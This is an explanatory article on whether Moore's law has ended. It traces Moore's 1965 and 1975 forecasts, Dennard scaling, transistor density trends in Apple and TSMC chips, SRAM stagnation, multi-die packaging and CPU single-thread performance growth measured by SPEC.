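# Has Moore's law ended? Performance trends in CPUs, GPUs and phone chips

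## What does Moore's law say, and what would count as its end?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. The first microprocessors, in the early 1970s, had a few thousand transistors, and large processors today have tens of billions. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded Intel in 1968. It describes how fast the industry has improved its chips and is not a law of physics, but chipmakers have long used it as a timetable.

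Industry leaders disagree about whether Moore's law has ended. In September 2022, Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, said it was dead. That same month, Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* compares the two statements and suggests that loose definitions cause much of the disagreement, and the history of the term supports this explanation.

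### The claims of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. Integrated circuits, which put several components on one chip, were then so expensive that the military was their main customer. In a talk transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore explained that he wanted to show that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics.

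Moore (1965) based his argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* on cost. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it carries, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But a single defect can ruin a whole chip, and more components mean more chances of a defect. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls sceptics' objection that if only a fifth of transistors worked, a circuit of eight would work fewer than three times in a million. Plotting cost per component against the number of components therefore gives a U-shaped curve, with the lowest cost on chips of intermediate complexity. In 1965 the minimum was at about 50 components. Moore expected it to move to 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and to 65,000 by 1975, roughly a doubling every year.

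Moore's extrapolation was rough. It was based on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. According to Microprocessor Report (2004), doubling strictly every year from 50 components in 1965 gives 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. Moore did not call the trend a law in the article. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, later coined the phrase "Moore's law".

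Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the annual doubling had roughly held. Between 1959 and 1975 the component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20, finer lines a factor of 32, and "device and circuit cleverness", which largely meant squeezing waste space out of the layout, the remaining factor of about 100. Finer lines and cleverness together had raised density some 3,200-fold. The newest memory chips had almost no waste space left, so Moore forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The slowdown came at once. Moore had expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to keep up the old rate for a few more years, but stray radiation corrupted its data and Intel abandoned it.

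Moore also changed which chips he tracked in 1975, though this drew less notice. His 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but his 1975 curve followed the most complex chip available, as Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. The most complex chip of its year may cost more per component than a simpler one. Tuomi also doubts the last point on the 1975 curve, a 16,384-bit memory chip that Moore counted as having about 64,000 components.

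The popular figure of 18 months appears in neither forecast. "I never said 18 months", Moore told Scientific American in a 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*. He traced it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. Microprocessor Report instead attributes the figure to unnamed people who took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account seems more likely because it names a person and explains his reasoning. If it is right, the 18 months originally described performance rather than transistor counts.

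The doubling period makes a large difference over a few decades. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Microprocessor Report calculates that a chip in 2004 would have 27.4 trillion transistors if the count doubled every 12 months, 3.3 billion if it doubled every 18 months and 37 million if it doubled every 24. Intel's Pentium 4 of that year had 125 million, which corresponds to a doubling about every 22 months.

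### Four claims under one name

At least four claims are now called Moore's law. One is that transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubles every two years. Another is that the number of transistors per chip doubles, which a maker can also achieve by making the chip bigger. A third is that the cost per transistor falls. It halves every two years if the number of transistors per chip doubles and the chip costs no more. The fourth is that performance doubles, either at the rate House claimed or more slowly.

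An invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a firm replaces a processor after two years with the following result.

| | Old chip | New chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 100 | 150 | ×1.5 |
| Area (mm²) | 100 | 133 | ×1.33 |
| Transistors (billion) | 10 | 20 | ×2 |
| Manufacturing cost per mm² | $0.50 | $0.75 | ×1.5 |
| Cost of the chip | $50 | $100 | ×2 |
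| Cost per billion transistors | $5 | $5 | none |
| Cores of the same design and speed | 8 | 16 | ×2 |

The transistor count has doubled on schedule, but density has not, and the cost per transistor has not changed. A program that can spread its work over 16 cores may run almost twice as fast, while one that uses a single core gains nothing. If the firm had instead kept the count at 10 billion on a process with twice the density, it would have halved the area, and a chart of transistors per chip would have shown no progress.

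Transistor count and processor performance have also changed separately in real products. Tuomi notes that in 1998 Intel raised the transistor count of its 300 MHz Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million within a few months by moving fast memory onto the chip, while the processor itself hardly changed. Intel's 486, in contrast, became faster with the same number of transistors. According to Mollick (2006), a history of the law, it ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and 41 million in 1991.

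### Why smaller transistors used to mean faster chips

For about thirty years, a second regularity, now called Dennard scaling, helped turn the additional transistors from Moore's law into faster chips. It says that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so power per unit of area stays constant. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, a 1974 paper by the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues, set out the rules for shrinking a transistor.

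The reason lies in the formula for the power that a switching circuit draws:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much charge the circuit must move for each volt, and frequency is the number of clock cycles per second. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame derive the formula. Charging a gate turns ½CV² of energy into heat and stores the same amount, which becomes heat when the gate discharges. A full cycle therefore converts CV² to heat, and multiplying by the frequency gives the power.

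A typical step from one process node (generation of manufacturing technology) to the next shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. The transistor then takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, and its capacitance falls to 0.7. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, the voltage-squared term falls to 0.49. The transistor switches faster, so the frequency can rise by a factor of about 1.43. Each transistor therefore uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old power. Because power and area both roughly halve, the designer can fit twice as many transistors on the chip and run them about 40% faster without producing more heat. Moore had already noted in 1965 that shrinking allowed higher speed at the same power per unit area.

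If the voltage stays constant, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, so each transistor draws as much power as before in half the space, and the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even if the clock speed doesn't increase, it rises by about 40%.

Around 2005 the voltage stopped falling, at roughly one volt. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold if the transistor is to stay fast. But the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows exponentially as the threshold drops. The rate of that growth depends on temperature rather than transistor size, so further shrinking doesn't solve the problem. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the transistor's gate. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that this was a problem in layers less than seven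 atoms thick, and dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when chipmakers introduced a new insulator. Moore had described an experimental version that cut this leakage more than a hundredfold, but the new insulator did not solve the threshold problem.

Clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising, and many people took the stall for the end of Moore's law. Microprocessor Report was already complaining about this in December 2004, after Intel had backed away from higher clock speeds for the Pentium 4. It argued that the law concerns how many components fit on a chip, not clock frequency. That is correct for Moore's own versions, but the stall seriously weakened House's version, because half of its reasoning had rested on faster transistors.

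### Three kinds of processor and how to measure them

After the stall, a chip's gains depended more on how it used its extra transistors, which varies among the main kinds of processor. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, runs a few streams of instructions as fast as possible. It uses much of its area for fast memory and for circuits that predict which instruction comes next. A GPU, originally designed for graphics and now the main processor for AI, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. More transistors allow more units, which speed up work that can be divided among them. A phone chip combines a CPU, a GPU and other units on one piece of silicon. It runs on a battery and has no fan, so power limits it more tightly than the other two.

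Single-thread performance is how fast a chip runs one stream of instructions, so extra cores don't improve it. Throughput is the total work a chip does per unit of time with all its cores busy. SPEC CPU, a benchmark suite from an industry consortium, measures both. It times a set of real programs, such as compilers and physical simulations, and reports the speed relative to a reference machine. One mode times a single run of each program, and another runs many copies at the same time. The tester compiles the programs first, so a better compiler can raise the score of an unchanged chip.

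Geekbench is a commercial test that runs similar everyday tasks on phones and desktop computers and gives a single-core and a multi-core score, so it is usually used to compare the two. Because the test takes only minutes, it can overstate the sustained performance of a phone, which may slow down as it warms up.

Peak FLOP/s, the usual figure for GPUs, is the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) that the chip could perform each second if every unit were always busy. It is calculated rather than measured. For example, a hypothetical GPU with 10,000 units, each completing two operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, has a peak of 40 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs fall short, often because data arrive too slowly. The peak also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Halving the bits commonly doubles the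 peak, so a comparison between two GPUs means little unless the format is the same.

### From growth rates to a verdict

Some sources give annual growth and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)ᵀ = 2. Solving for T gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Moore, 1965) | 1 year | ×1,024 |
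| 59% (House) | 1.5 years | about ×100 |
| 41% (Moore, 1975) | 2 years | about ×32 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | ×6.2 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | ×1.6 |

The formula assumes that growth compounds once a year, but published growth rates are not always calculated that way. Mollick finds that the density of memory chips grew by 31% a year from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, "or a doubling around every 26 months". With annual compounding, 31% growth means a doubling every 31 months. Mollick's two figures roughly agree only if the 31% is a continuous rate.

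Whether Moore's law has ended can only be judged over a long enough period. From the first microprocessor in 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 in 2000, with 42 million, transistor counts doubled every 24.5 months on average, but progress was irregular. Tuomi, who argues that the law cannot end because it never held, shows that the transistor counts of Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 chip, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Anyone judging from the early Pentiums alone would have declared the law over too soon. The measured rate also depends on how chips are dated. By Tuomi's account, the 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 by availability and perhaps from 1983 by sales volume.

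Moore's law can also be defined so loosely that it never fails. Mollick describes it as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, each inheriting the reputation of the last. Gelsinger came close to adding another when he put the real doubling time nearer to three years, within months of presenting a slide in which he promised two, as The Chip Letter reports. Doubling every three years is fast progress, but it falls short of the law's stated rate. It gives growth of 26% a year and a tenfold gain in a decade, compared with a 32-fold gain under the 1975 version.

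The same rates therefore have to apply to every kind of evidence. A measure keeps pace with Moore's law if it doubles about every two years, or grows by about 41% a year, over at least five years and preferably ten. It has slowed if doubling takes clearly longer than two years but no more than ten, as it does at 20% growth a year. It has ended if doubling takes more than ten years, which means growth below about 7% a year. The ten-year line is a convention, but a reasonable one, because most people replace a computer sooner and would never see a doubling. For costs, the measure is transistors or performance per dollar. A single chip can fall into different categories for its density, cost and speed.

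## Are transistors still getting denser?

The claim about transistor density depends more directly on manufacturing than the other claims called Moore's law, because chipmakers cannot increase density by making larger chips.

Transistor density grew at a steady rate for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors on 12 mm², or 188 per mm². Apple's A14, a phone chip of 2020, had 11.8 billion on 88 mm², or 134 million per mm². That is a 700,000-fold rise in 49 years, or a doubling about every 2.5 years. The densest chips in between stayed close to this rate, even though the industry changed the design of its transistors several times and the machines that print the finest lines arrived many years late. Density doubled a little more slowly than the two years of Moore's law, but chips also got larger, so transistor counts kept up.

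Density has grown much more slowly since 2020. The 3 nm generation, which reached phones in 2023, made the densest chips only about 35% denser. Apple's M1, a laptop chip from the same 5 nm generation as the A14, has 16 billion transistors on about 119 mm², or about 134 million per mm². Some sources give 227 million per mm² for the M1, but that must be wrong. It would also mean that density fell with the 3 nm generation.

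### Density from one process to the next

Process node names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" no longer match any length on the chip, so the only way to tell how much each node has increased transistor density is to look at finished chips. Apple's phone chips are useful for comparing nodes because Apple is usually among the first customers for a new process and the chips have stayed similar in size. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, has produced most of them.

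| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors (billion) | Area (mm²) | Density (million per mm²) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A7 | 2013 | 28 nm | 1.0 | 102 | 9.8 | |
| A8 | 2014 | 20 nm | 2.0 | 89 | 22.5 | ×2.3 |
| A10 | 2016 | 16 nm | 3.3 | 125 | 26.4 | ×1.17 |
| A11 | 2017 | 10 nm | 4.3 | 89.2 | 48.2 | ×1.83 |
| A12 | 2018 | 7 nm | 6.9 | 83.3 | 82.9 | ×1.72 |
| A14 | 2020 | 5 nm | 11.8 | 88 | 134 | ×1.62 |
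| A17 Pro | 2023 | 3 nm | 19 | 103.8 | 183 | ×1.37 |

The A14 and the A17 Pro appeared almost exactly three years apart, and each was Apple's first phone chip on a new process, so the comparison is fair to both. The doubling time follows from the ratio of their densities:

ratio = (19 / 103.8) ÷ (11.8 / 88) = 1.365

doubling time = 3 years × ln 2 / ln 1.365 = 6.7 years

Three years is too short to judge the trend, and density grew faster over longer periods. It doubled every 4.4 years from the A12 to the A17 Pro, and every 2.4 years over the decade from 2013 to 2023. Most of the decade's gain came between 2013 and 2020, when density doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than Moore forecast in 1975.

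Density growth has slowed before and recovered. Between the A8 and the A10, density rose by only 17% in two years, because TSMC's 16 nm process introduced a new transistor shape but kept roughly the same wiring as the 20 nm process. The next process increased density by 83%. That recovery gives some reason to expect the current slowdown to pass, but the earlier slowdown lasted two years and the current one has lasted six.

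Apple's newer chips are harder to assess because the company no longer publishes their transistor counts. It gave none for the A18 chips of 2024, and Wccftech suggests this was because they use the second version of TSMC's 3 nm process, N3E, which is less dense than the first. According to TechInsights' *Apple iPhone News*, redesigned circuit blocks kept the A18 Pro, at 105 mm², close to the size of the A17 Pro. The phone maker Xiaomi also used N3E for its XRING 01, which has 19 billion transistors in 109 mm², according to Sohail in *Xiaomi’s XRING 01 Has The Smallest Die Size For Any Current-Generation 3nm*. That is 174 million per mm², about 5% below the A17 Pro.

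### Why finished chips gain less than foundries promise

TSMC claimed a 1.8-fold increase in density for its 5 nm process. Apple's A14, made on that process, was 1.49 times as dense as its predecessor, the A13, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020), or 1.55 times based on the A13's published transistor count and area. Apple's earlier chips had reached at least 90% of the density theoretically possible on their process, but the A14 reached 78%.

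Most of the gap comes from the mix of circuits on the chip. TSMC's 1.8 applies to logic, the circuits that calculate. SRAM, the fast memory built from transistors on the processor itself, shrank by a factor of only 1.35. SemiAnalysis cites a TSMC estimate that a typical phone chip is 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog and input/output circuits. If the last group does not shrink at all, the same design on the new process takes up this share of its old area:

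0.6 / 1.8 + 0.3 / 1.35 + 0.1 = 0.66

The whole chip therefore becomes about 1.5 times as dense (1 / 0.66), which is close to what Apple achieved. The next step is harder because logic now fills only about half of the smaller chip. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the chip's area would fall by only about half unless the other parts shrank too.

Logic has shrunk fastest partly because designers could still save space in it, for example by using fewer or narrower transistors in each gate. An SRAM cell, which stores one bit in six transistors, leaves little room for such savings. Four transistors form two inverters, each feeding its output into the other, so the pair keeps its state while it has power. The other two connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it. Designers already build the cell from some of the smallest transistors the process allows. Very small transistors also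 vary randomly in strength, and a cell whose transistors are badly matched may lose its bit during a read or fail to accept a new one. Even rare mismatches matter because a processor has hundreds of millions of cells.

Wires gain resistance as they shrink. A wire's resistance per millimetre is inversely proportional to its cross-section, so shrinking its width and height to 0.7 times their previous size doubles the resistance. In the narrowest wires it rises even faster, because electrons scatter off the sides and because the lining that holds the copper in place takes up a larger share of the width. If the wires cannot shrink as fast as the transistors, designers must add wiring layers or spread the transistors out. Analog and input/output circuits shrink least because they have to handle voltages and currents that are set outside the chip.

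Designers also give up density for speed. In 2019 AMD's eight-core CPU die had 51 million transistors per mm² on TSMC's 7 nm process, while Apple's A13 had 86 million on a process of the same generation. Fast circuits need larger transistors and more space between them, so a foundry's densest layout is often the wrong choice for a desktop or server CPU.

TSMC's more recent density figures describe a mixed chip rather than logic alone, and real products come closer to matching them. 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists N3E as 1.3 times as dense, most likely compared with the 5 nm process. The XRING 01 is 1.3 times as dense as the A14. The claimed gain therefore fell from 1.8 times at 5 nm to 1.3 times at 3 nm partly because TSMC changed what it reports.

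### On-chip memory has slowed the most

SRAM has become only slightly denser since 2020, whether measured by the area of one cell or by megabits per square millimetre.

| Process | Production from | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm | 2020 | 0.021 | about 32 |
| TSMC 3 nm, first version (N3) | 2022 | 0.0199 | 33.55 |
| TSMC 3 nm, second version (N3E) | 2023 | 0.021 | 31.8 |
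| TSMC 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | 0.021 | 38.1 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 0.021 | 38.1 |

The density for 5 nm is inferred from N3E, which has the same cell size. Published cell sizes for the 2 nm generation differ. 3DTested gives 0.0175 µm² for N2, and *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* concluded from this figure that Intel was well behind. But TSMC's own 2025 research paper describes a 0.021 µm² cell. IEEE Spectrum (2025), reporting on the conference where TSMC and Intel presented their results, gives that cell size and a density of 38.1 Mb/mm² for both companies. A later Intel design, described in *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology*, has nearly the same density.

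If the larger figure is right, the cell is no smaller than it was in 2020, and the improvement came from the circuits around it. Cells of 0.021 µm² with nothing between them would hold 47.6 Mb/mm². The cells therefore fill 67% of the memory block at 31.8 Mb/mm² and 80% at 38.1 Mb/mm². The rest holds the circuits that select cells and read and write their contents. Even a block made entirely of cells would be only 25% denser than today's, so chipmakers can repeat this kind of gain only a little longer.

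The size of the latest gain in SRAM density depends on the starting point. TSMC's 2 nm SRAM is 20% denser than its N3E SRAM, but IEEE Spectrum reports gains of 12% for TSMC and up to 23% for Intel. Even if density rose 20% over the five years from 5 nm to 2 nm, it would take about 19 years to double at that rate. By the ten-year standard, SRAM is the only part of the chip for which Moore's law has clearly ended.

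SRAM's slow progress affects the whole processor because designers keep adding memory, and the effect grows as SRAM takes up a larger share of the chip's area. The usual density figure can hide this because SRAM's transistors are tightly packed. At six transistors per bit, 38.1 Mb/mm² is about 229 million transistors per mm², more than the average for the A17 Pro. Adding memory can therefore raise a chip's transistor density without any improvement in manufacturing.

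### Density without finer lines

Much of the recent gain in logic density has come from rearranging circuits rather than printing them more finely. One change is to the shape of the transistor. In the previous design, the channel that carries the current is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Carrying more current requires more fins side by side, which take up area. A gate-all-around transistor has a channel made of several thin horizontal sheets, stacked vertically, with the gate surrounding each. It can carry more current without taking up more area, and the gate controls the channel better, which reduces leakage. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* found these stacks in Samsung's 2 nm phone chip under the microscope.

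Chipmakers can also increase density by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. On an ordinary chip, the power wires share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires, and they have to be wide because they carry large currents. Moving them leaves more room for the signal wires and allows smaller circuit cells, without making any line finer. Intel's 18A process combines back-side power with gate-all-around transistors, and Intel claims that it is over 30% denser than its predecessor, Intel 3 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*). TSMC's first 2 nm process keeps the power wires on the front. A later TSMC process moves them to the back, and 3DTested lists its density gain as 7% to 10%, which suggests that the power wiring accounts for only part of Intel's improvement. Back-side power seems to do little for SRAM, since TSMC matched Intel's SRAM density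 without it.

Smaller-scale layout changes can also increase density. Logic cells sit in rows, and the height of a row depends on how many parallel wires cross it. If designers rework the cells to need six wires instead of seven and a half, the row becomes 20% shorter with the same wire spacing. They can also place the contact for a gate directly above the transistor instead of beside it, or narrow the empty strip between neighbouring cells.

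These methods have reduced the need for finer lines, so the industry's roadmap now schedules some of those lines years later than before. But each method can give its main benefit only once. For example, after the power wires are removed from a cell, there are none left to remove, and a cell that needs five connections can't go from six wires to three. Stacking can be taken further, because designers could add more sheets or place one transistor on top of another, though extra layers make manufacturing harder.

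### What the first 2 nm products achieved

The first phones and computers with 2 nm processors went on sale in 2026, but their makers have not given densities that outsiders can check. Samsung's Exynos 2600 came first, in the Galaxy S26+, and Apple followed in August with the M6 for Macs. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals M6 as First-Ever 2nm Chip* (2026), Apple said the process packs more transistors into a smaller die, and the M6 has two more CPU cores and two more GPU cores than the M5. Apple did not say how much the density increased.

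Apple's A20 Pro phone chip, released in September, is about the same size as its predecessor, the A19 Pro, despite having more hardware (Schilling, 2026, *Apple A20 Pro*). It measures 8.00 by 12.35 mm, or 98.8 mm², compared with 98.6 mm² for the A19 Pro. Notebookcheck reports that it has seven GPU cores instead of six, and 32 cores instead of 16 in its Neural Engine, the unit for AI tasks. Its transistor count remains unknown, and *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) leaves the entry blank.

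Fitting more hardware in the same area suggests higher transistor density, but better design can have the same effect. The A19 Pro was 6% smaller than the A18 Pro, while TSMC's process had become only 4% denser. Sohail credits Apple's designers with fitting in higher-performance cores as well, in *A19, A19 Pro Are Up To 10% Smaller Than A18, A18 Pro*.

MacRumors' *Samsung Announces World's First 2nm Mobile Chip Ahead of Apple* (2025) gives TSMC's figure of about 15% for the density gain from its 3 nm process to its 2 nm process. If the A20 Pro achieved all of that gain over the XRING 01's 174 million transistors per mm², it has about 200 million. Starting from the A17 Pro's 183 million gives 210 million, which is probably too high because TSMC compares its 2 nm process with N3E, which is less dense than the A17 Pro's process. Measured from the A14's 134 million in 2020, these estimates correspond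 to doubling times of about ten and nine years, respectively.

Density growth in phone chips has therefore slowed to roughly the point at which the trend would count as over by the ten-year standard. At the old pace of a doubling every 2.5 years, the A20 Pro would have about 700 million transistors per mm². Leading chips have often fallen behind the long-term trend shortly before a new process arrived and then caught up, but this time the new process has closed little of the gap.

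### More silicon instead of denser silicon

Transistor counts have kept rising faster than density because chipmakers use more silicon in each product. The simplest way to do this is to make a larger die, the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Apple's M1 and M1 Max have almost the same density, but the M1 Max has 57 billion transistors and the M1 has 16 billion because their dies measure 420 mm² and 119 mm², respectively.

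A single die can grow only so far. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, covers at most about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, already measured 826 mm². Large dies also suffer more from defects, as Moore had argued in 1965. Suppose a process leaves one random defect per 1,000 mm² on average. The share of dies without a defect is then

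e^(−area / 1,000)

This yield is 45% for an 800 mm² die and 82% for a 200 mm² die. A maker who tests small dies and assembles only the good ones can therefore use far more of the wafer. In practice the difference is smaller, because makers also sell large dies with faulty cores switched off.

Putting several dies in one package avoids both limits. Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 joins two dies of nearly the maximum size and two smaller ones for input and output. It has 336 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100, so the count doubled about every 2.3 years, not far from Moore's pace. The second large die accounts for a factor of two, and without it the doubling time would have been about 3.7 years. That is still faster than in phone chips, partly because the A100 came from the older 7 nm generation and had only 66 million transistors per mm².

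The AI company Cerebras has taken this furthest by leaving the wafer uncut. Its Wafer Scale Engine 2 has 2.6 trillion transistors on 46,225 mm². That is about 220 times as many transistors as the A14 has, at less than half the density.

Separate dies also let a designer choose a suitable process for each circuit. AMD's Ryzen 7 3700X, a desktop CPU from 2019, has its cores on a 74 mm² die made on a 7 nm process and its input/output circuits on a 125 mm² die made on a 12 nm process. The input/output circuits would have gained little from the 7 nm process. Even phone chips, where space is tight, have begun to use separate dies. Samsung's Exynos 2600 departs from the single-die layout of earlier generations, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones*.

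Makers can stack dies as well as place them side by side, which offers a way around the SRAM problem. In 2022 AMD added 26 billion transistors to a server processor by placing memory on top of its CPU dies. Stacking a denser kind of memory is still at the research stage. SemiAnalysis describes a TSMC test chip with DRAM, the type used for main memory, above the logic layer. The DRAM held 63.7 Mb/mm², less than twice the density of good SRAM.

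Moore wrote in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions, packaged separately and connected. Whether packages that combine several dies count towards Moore's law depends on which version of the law is meant. They satisfy the claim about transistors per chip if "chip" means the product a customer buys. They don't increase density within each die, and the extra silicon costs money, so a higher count no longer implies a lower cost per transistor. Signals also take more time and energy to travel between dies than within one.

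Growth from extra silicon lasts only while makers keep adding more of it. From the M1 Ultra of 2022 to the M3 Ultra of 2025, with two dies in both, the transistor count of Apple's largest Mac processor rose from 114 billion to 184 billion, a doubling time of 4.3 years. TNW's *Apple unveils M6 and M5 Ultra chips* reports that Apple moved to four dies for the M5 Ultra of 2026.

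## How much faster do CPUs get each year?

A single CPU core now gets about 10% faster each year, compared with about 50% in the 1990s. The total throughput of the largest server CPUs still doubles about every two years, because their makers keep adding cores. How much a program gains therefore depends mostly on whether it can use those cores.

### Why extra transistors barely speed up one program

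The time a program takes on one core is the product of three terms:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

A chess test from SPEC CPU 2026, the newest version of the SPEC suite, shows how running time depends on the number of instructions, the cycles each one takes and the length of a cycle. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), one part of the test ran 1,342 billion instructions in 77 seconds on an Intel i9-14900K, a desktop chip from 2023. At 5.7 GHz (5.7 billion cycles per second), a cycle takes 0.175 nanoseconds, so the core averaged 0.33 cycles per instruction, or about three instructions per cycle.

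The first term depends mainly on software. When jia.je let the compiler use the chip's newer instructions, one of which multiplies and adds 32 pairs of small numbers at once, the same work took only 447 billion instructions, about a third as many. Each instruction took slightly longer on average, 0.41 cycles, so the program ran 2.4 times faster, finishing in 32 seconds. Few programs can gain this much. The run time of the more traditional part of the same chess test, which has little repetitive arithmetic, fell only from 47 to 43 seconds. Existing software gains nothing until its developer rebuilds it, so for most users a new chip has to improve the other two terms.

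Clock speed, which sets the time per cycle, used to provide much of the improvement. It rose by almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003 and by less than 2% a year after that, according to the 2019 edition of Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook on processor design. The fastest desktop chips have done slightly better, at about 3% a year. They ran at 3.2 GHz in 2003 and at up to 6.0 GHz in short bursts in 2023, compared with the roughly 2,700 GHz they would have reached at the old rate.

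Heat has held clock speeds back since Dennard scaling ended. In 2012, IBM used advanced cooling to reach 5.5 GHz in a mainframe, but its next processors ran at lower frequencies (Flamm 2020, *Measuring Moore's Law*). Only one core of jia.je's i9 could run stably at 6.0 GHz, and even that core sometimes dropped to 4.7 GHz.

That leaves cycles per instruction, where designers can spend extra transistors in three main ways. All three give diminishing returns.

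Chip designers can make the core wider, so that it starts more instructions in each cycle. But a core can only start two instructions together if neither needs the other's result, and it has to check this while the program runs. Comparing every pair in a group of four instructions takes 6 checks, and in a group of eight it takes 28. Many programs also don't contain eight independent instructions in a row. Under Pollack's rule, an industry rule of thumb, a core's speed grows roughly with the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the transistors makes it about 41% faster.

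Better branch prediction also helps. A branch is a point where the program can continue in one of two ways, and the core predicts which one so that it can work ahead. In the traditional part of the chess test, about one instruction in ten was a branch. The i9 predicted 95% of them correctly but still got 2.6 billion wrong. If each wrong prediction wasted 15 cycles, which is plausible for such a core, together they took up about 15% of the run time. Halving the number of wrong predictions would then shorten the run time by only about 7%.

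The third option is a larger cache, the SRAM that keeps recently used data close to the core. Fetching data from main memory takes around 80 nanoseconds, or more than 400 cycles at 5.7 GHz, so avoiding even a few fetches is worthwhile. But doubling a cache typically eliminates only about 30% of fetches from main memory, and it takes up nearly twice the area because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking.

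Faster main memory shortens the remaining waits, though probably by less than one analysis suggests. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* fitted a model to 9,161 SPEC results. Across those systems, differences in memory speed were associated with a twofold difference in score, while differences in clock speed, from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, were associated with only a 22% difference. jia.je, in contrast, found that performance on a single chip rose in proportion to its clock speed. Newer servers have both faster memory and better cores, so the model probably attributes some of the gains from better cores to memory. Makers also often list a clock speed well below what a core reaches when it runs alone.

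Together, these improvements have raised performance by somewhat less than 10% a year. According to figures the blog Database Architects collected in 2023, AMD's server cores did 57% more work per cycle in late 2022 than in mid-2017, an increase of 8.7% a year.

### Single-thread growth since the 1980s

Three analyses of SPEC's integer tests, which cover tasks such as compiling and data compression, show how CPU speed has changed over several decades. In *Computer Architecture* (2025), Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis track the fastest machines of each period. Flamm uses only Intel desktop chips. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a trend to the results for each version of the tests.

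| Analysis | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and colleagues | 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| | 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| | since 2015 | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Flamm | 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| | 2000–2004 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| | 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| The Shape of Code | 1995 suite | 26% | 3.0 years |
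| | 2000 suite | 14% | 5.2 years |
| | 2006 suite | 14% | 5.3 years |
| | 2017 suite | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

All three show a large slowdown but differ on its size in the early 2010s. Estimates made at the time varied even more. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia put growth at about 5% a year, while a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-thread performance had started to fall.

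Compilers explain part of the disagreement. Hennessy and colleagues warn that since 2007 the fastest SPEC scores have come from compilers that automatically spread a program over several cores. Those scores therefore overstate the speed of one core. A single test can also distort the average. Scores on libquantum, a test in the 2006 suite that simulates a quantum computer, rose orders of magnitude above those on the other tests. SPEC averages its tests with a geometric mean, which only partly offsets such outliers. If one of twelve tests becomes 30 times faster and the rest stay the same, the overall score rises by a third.

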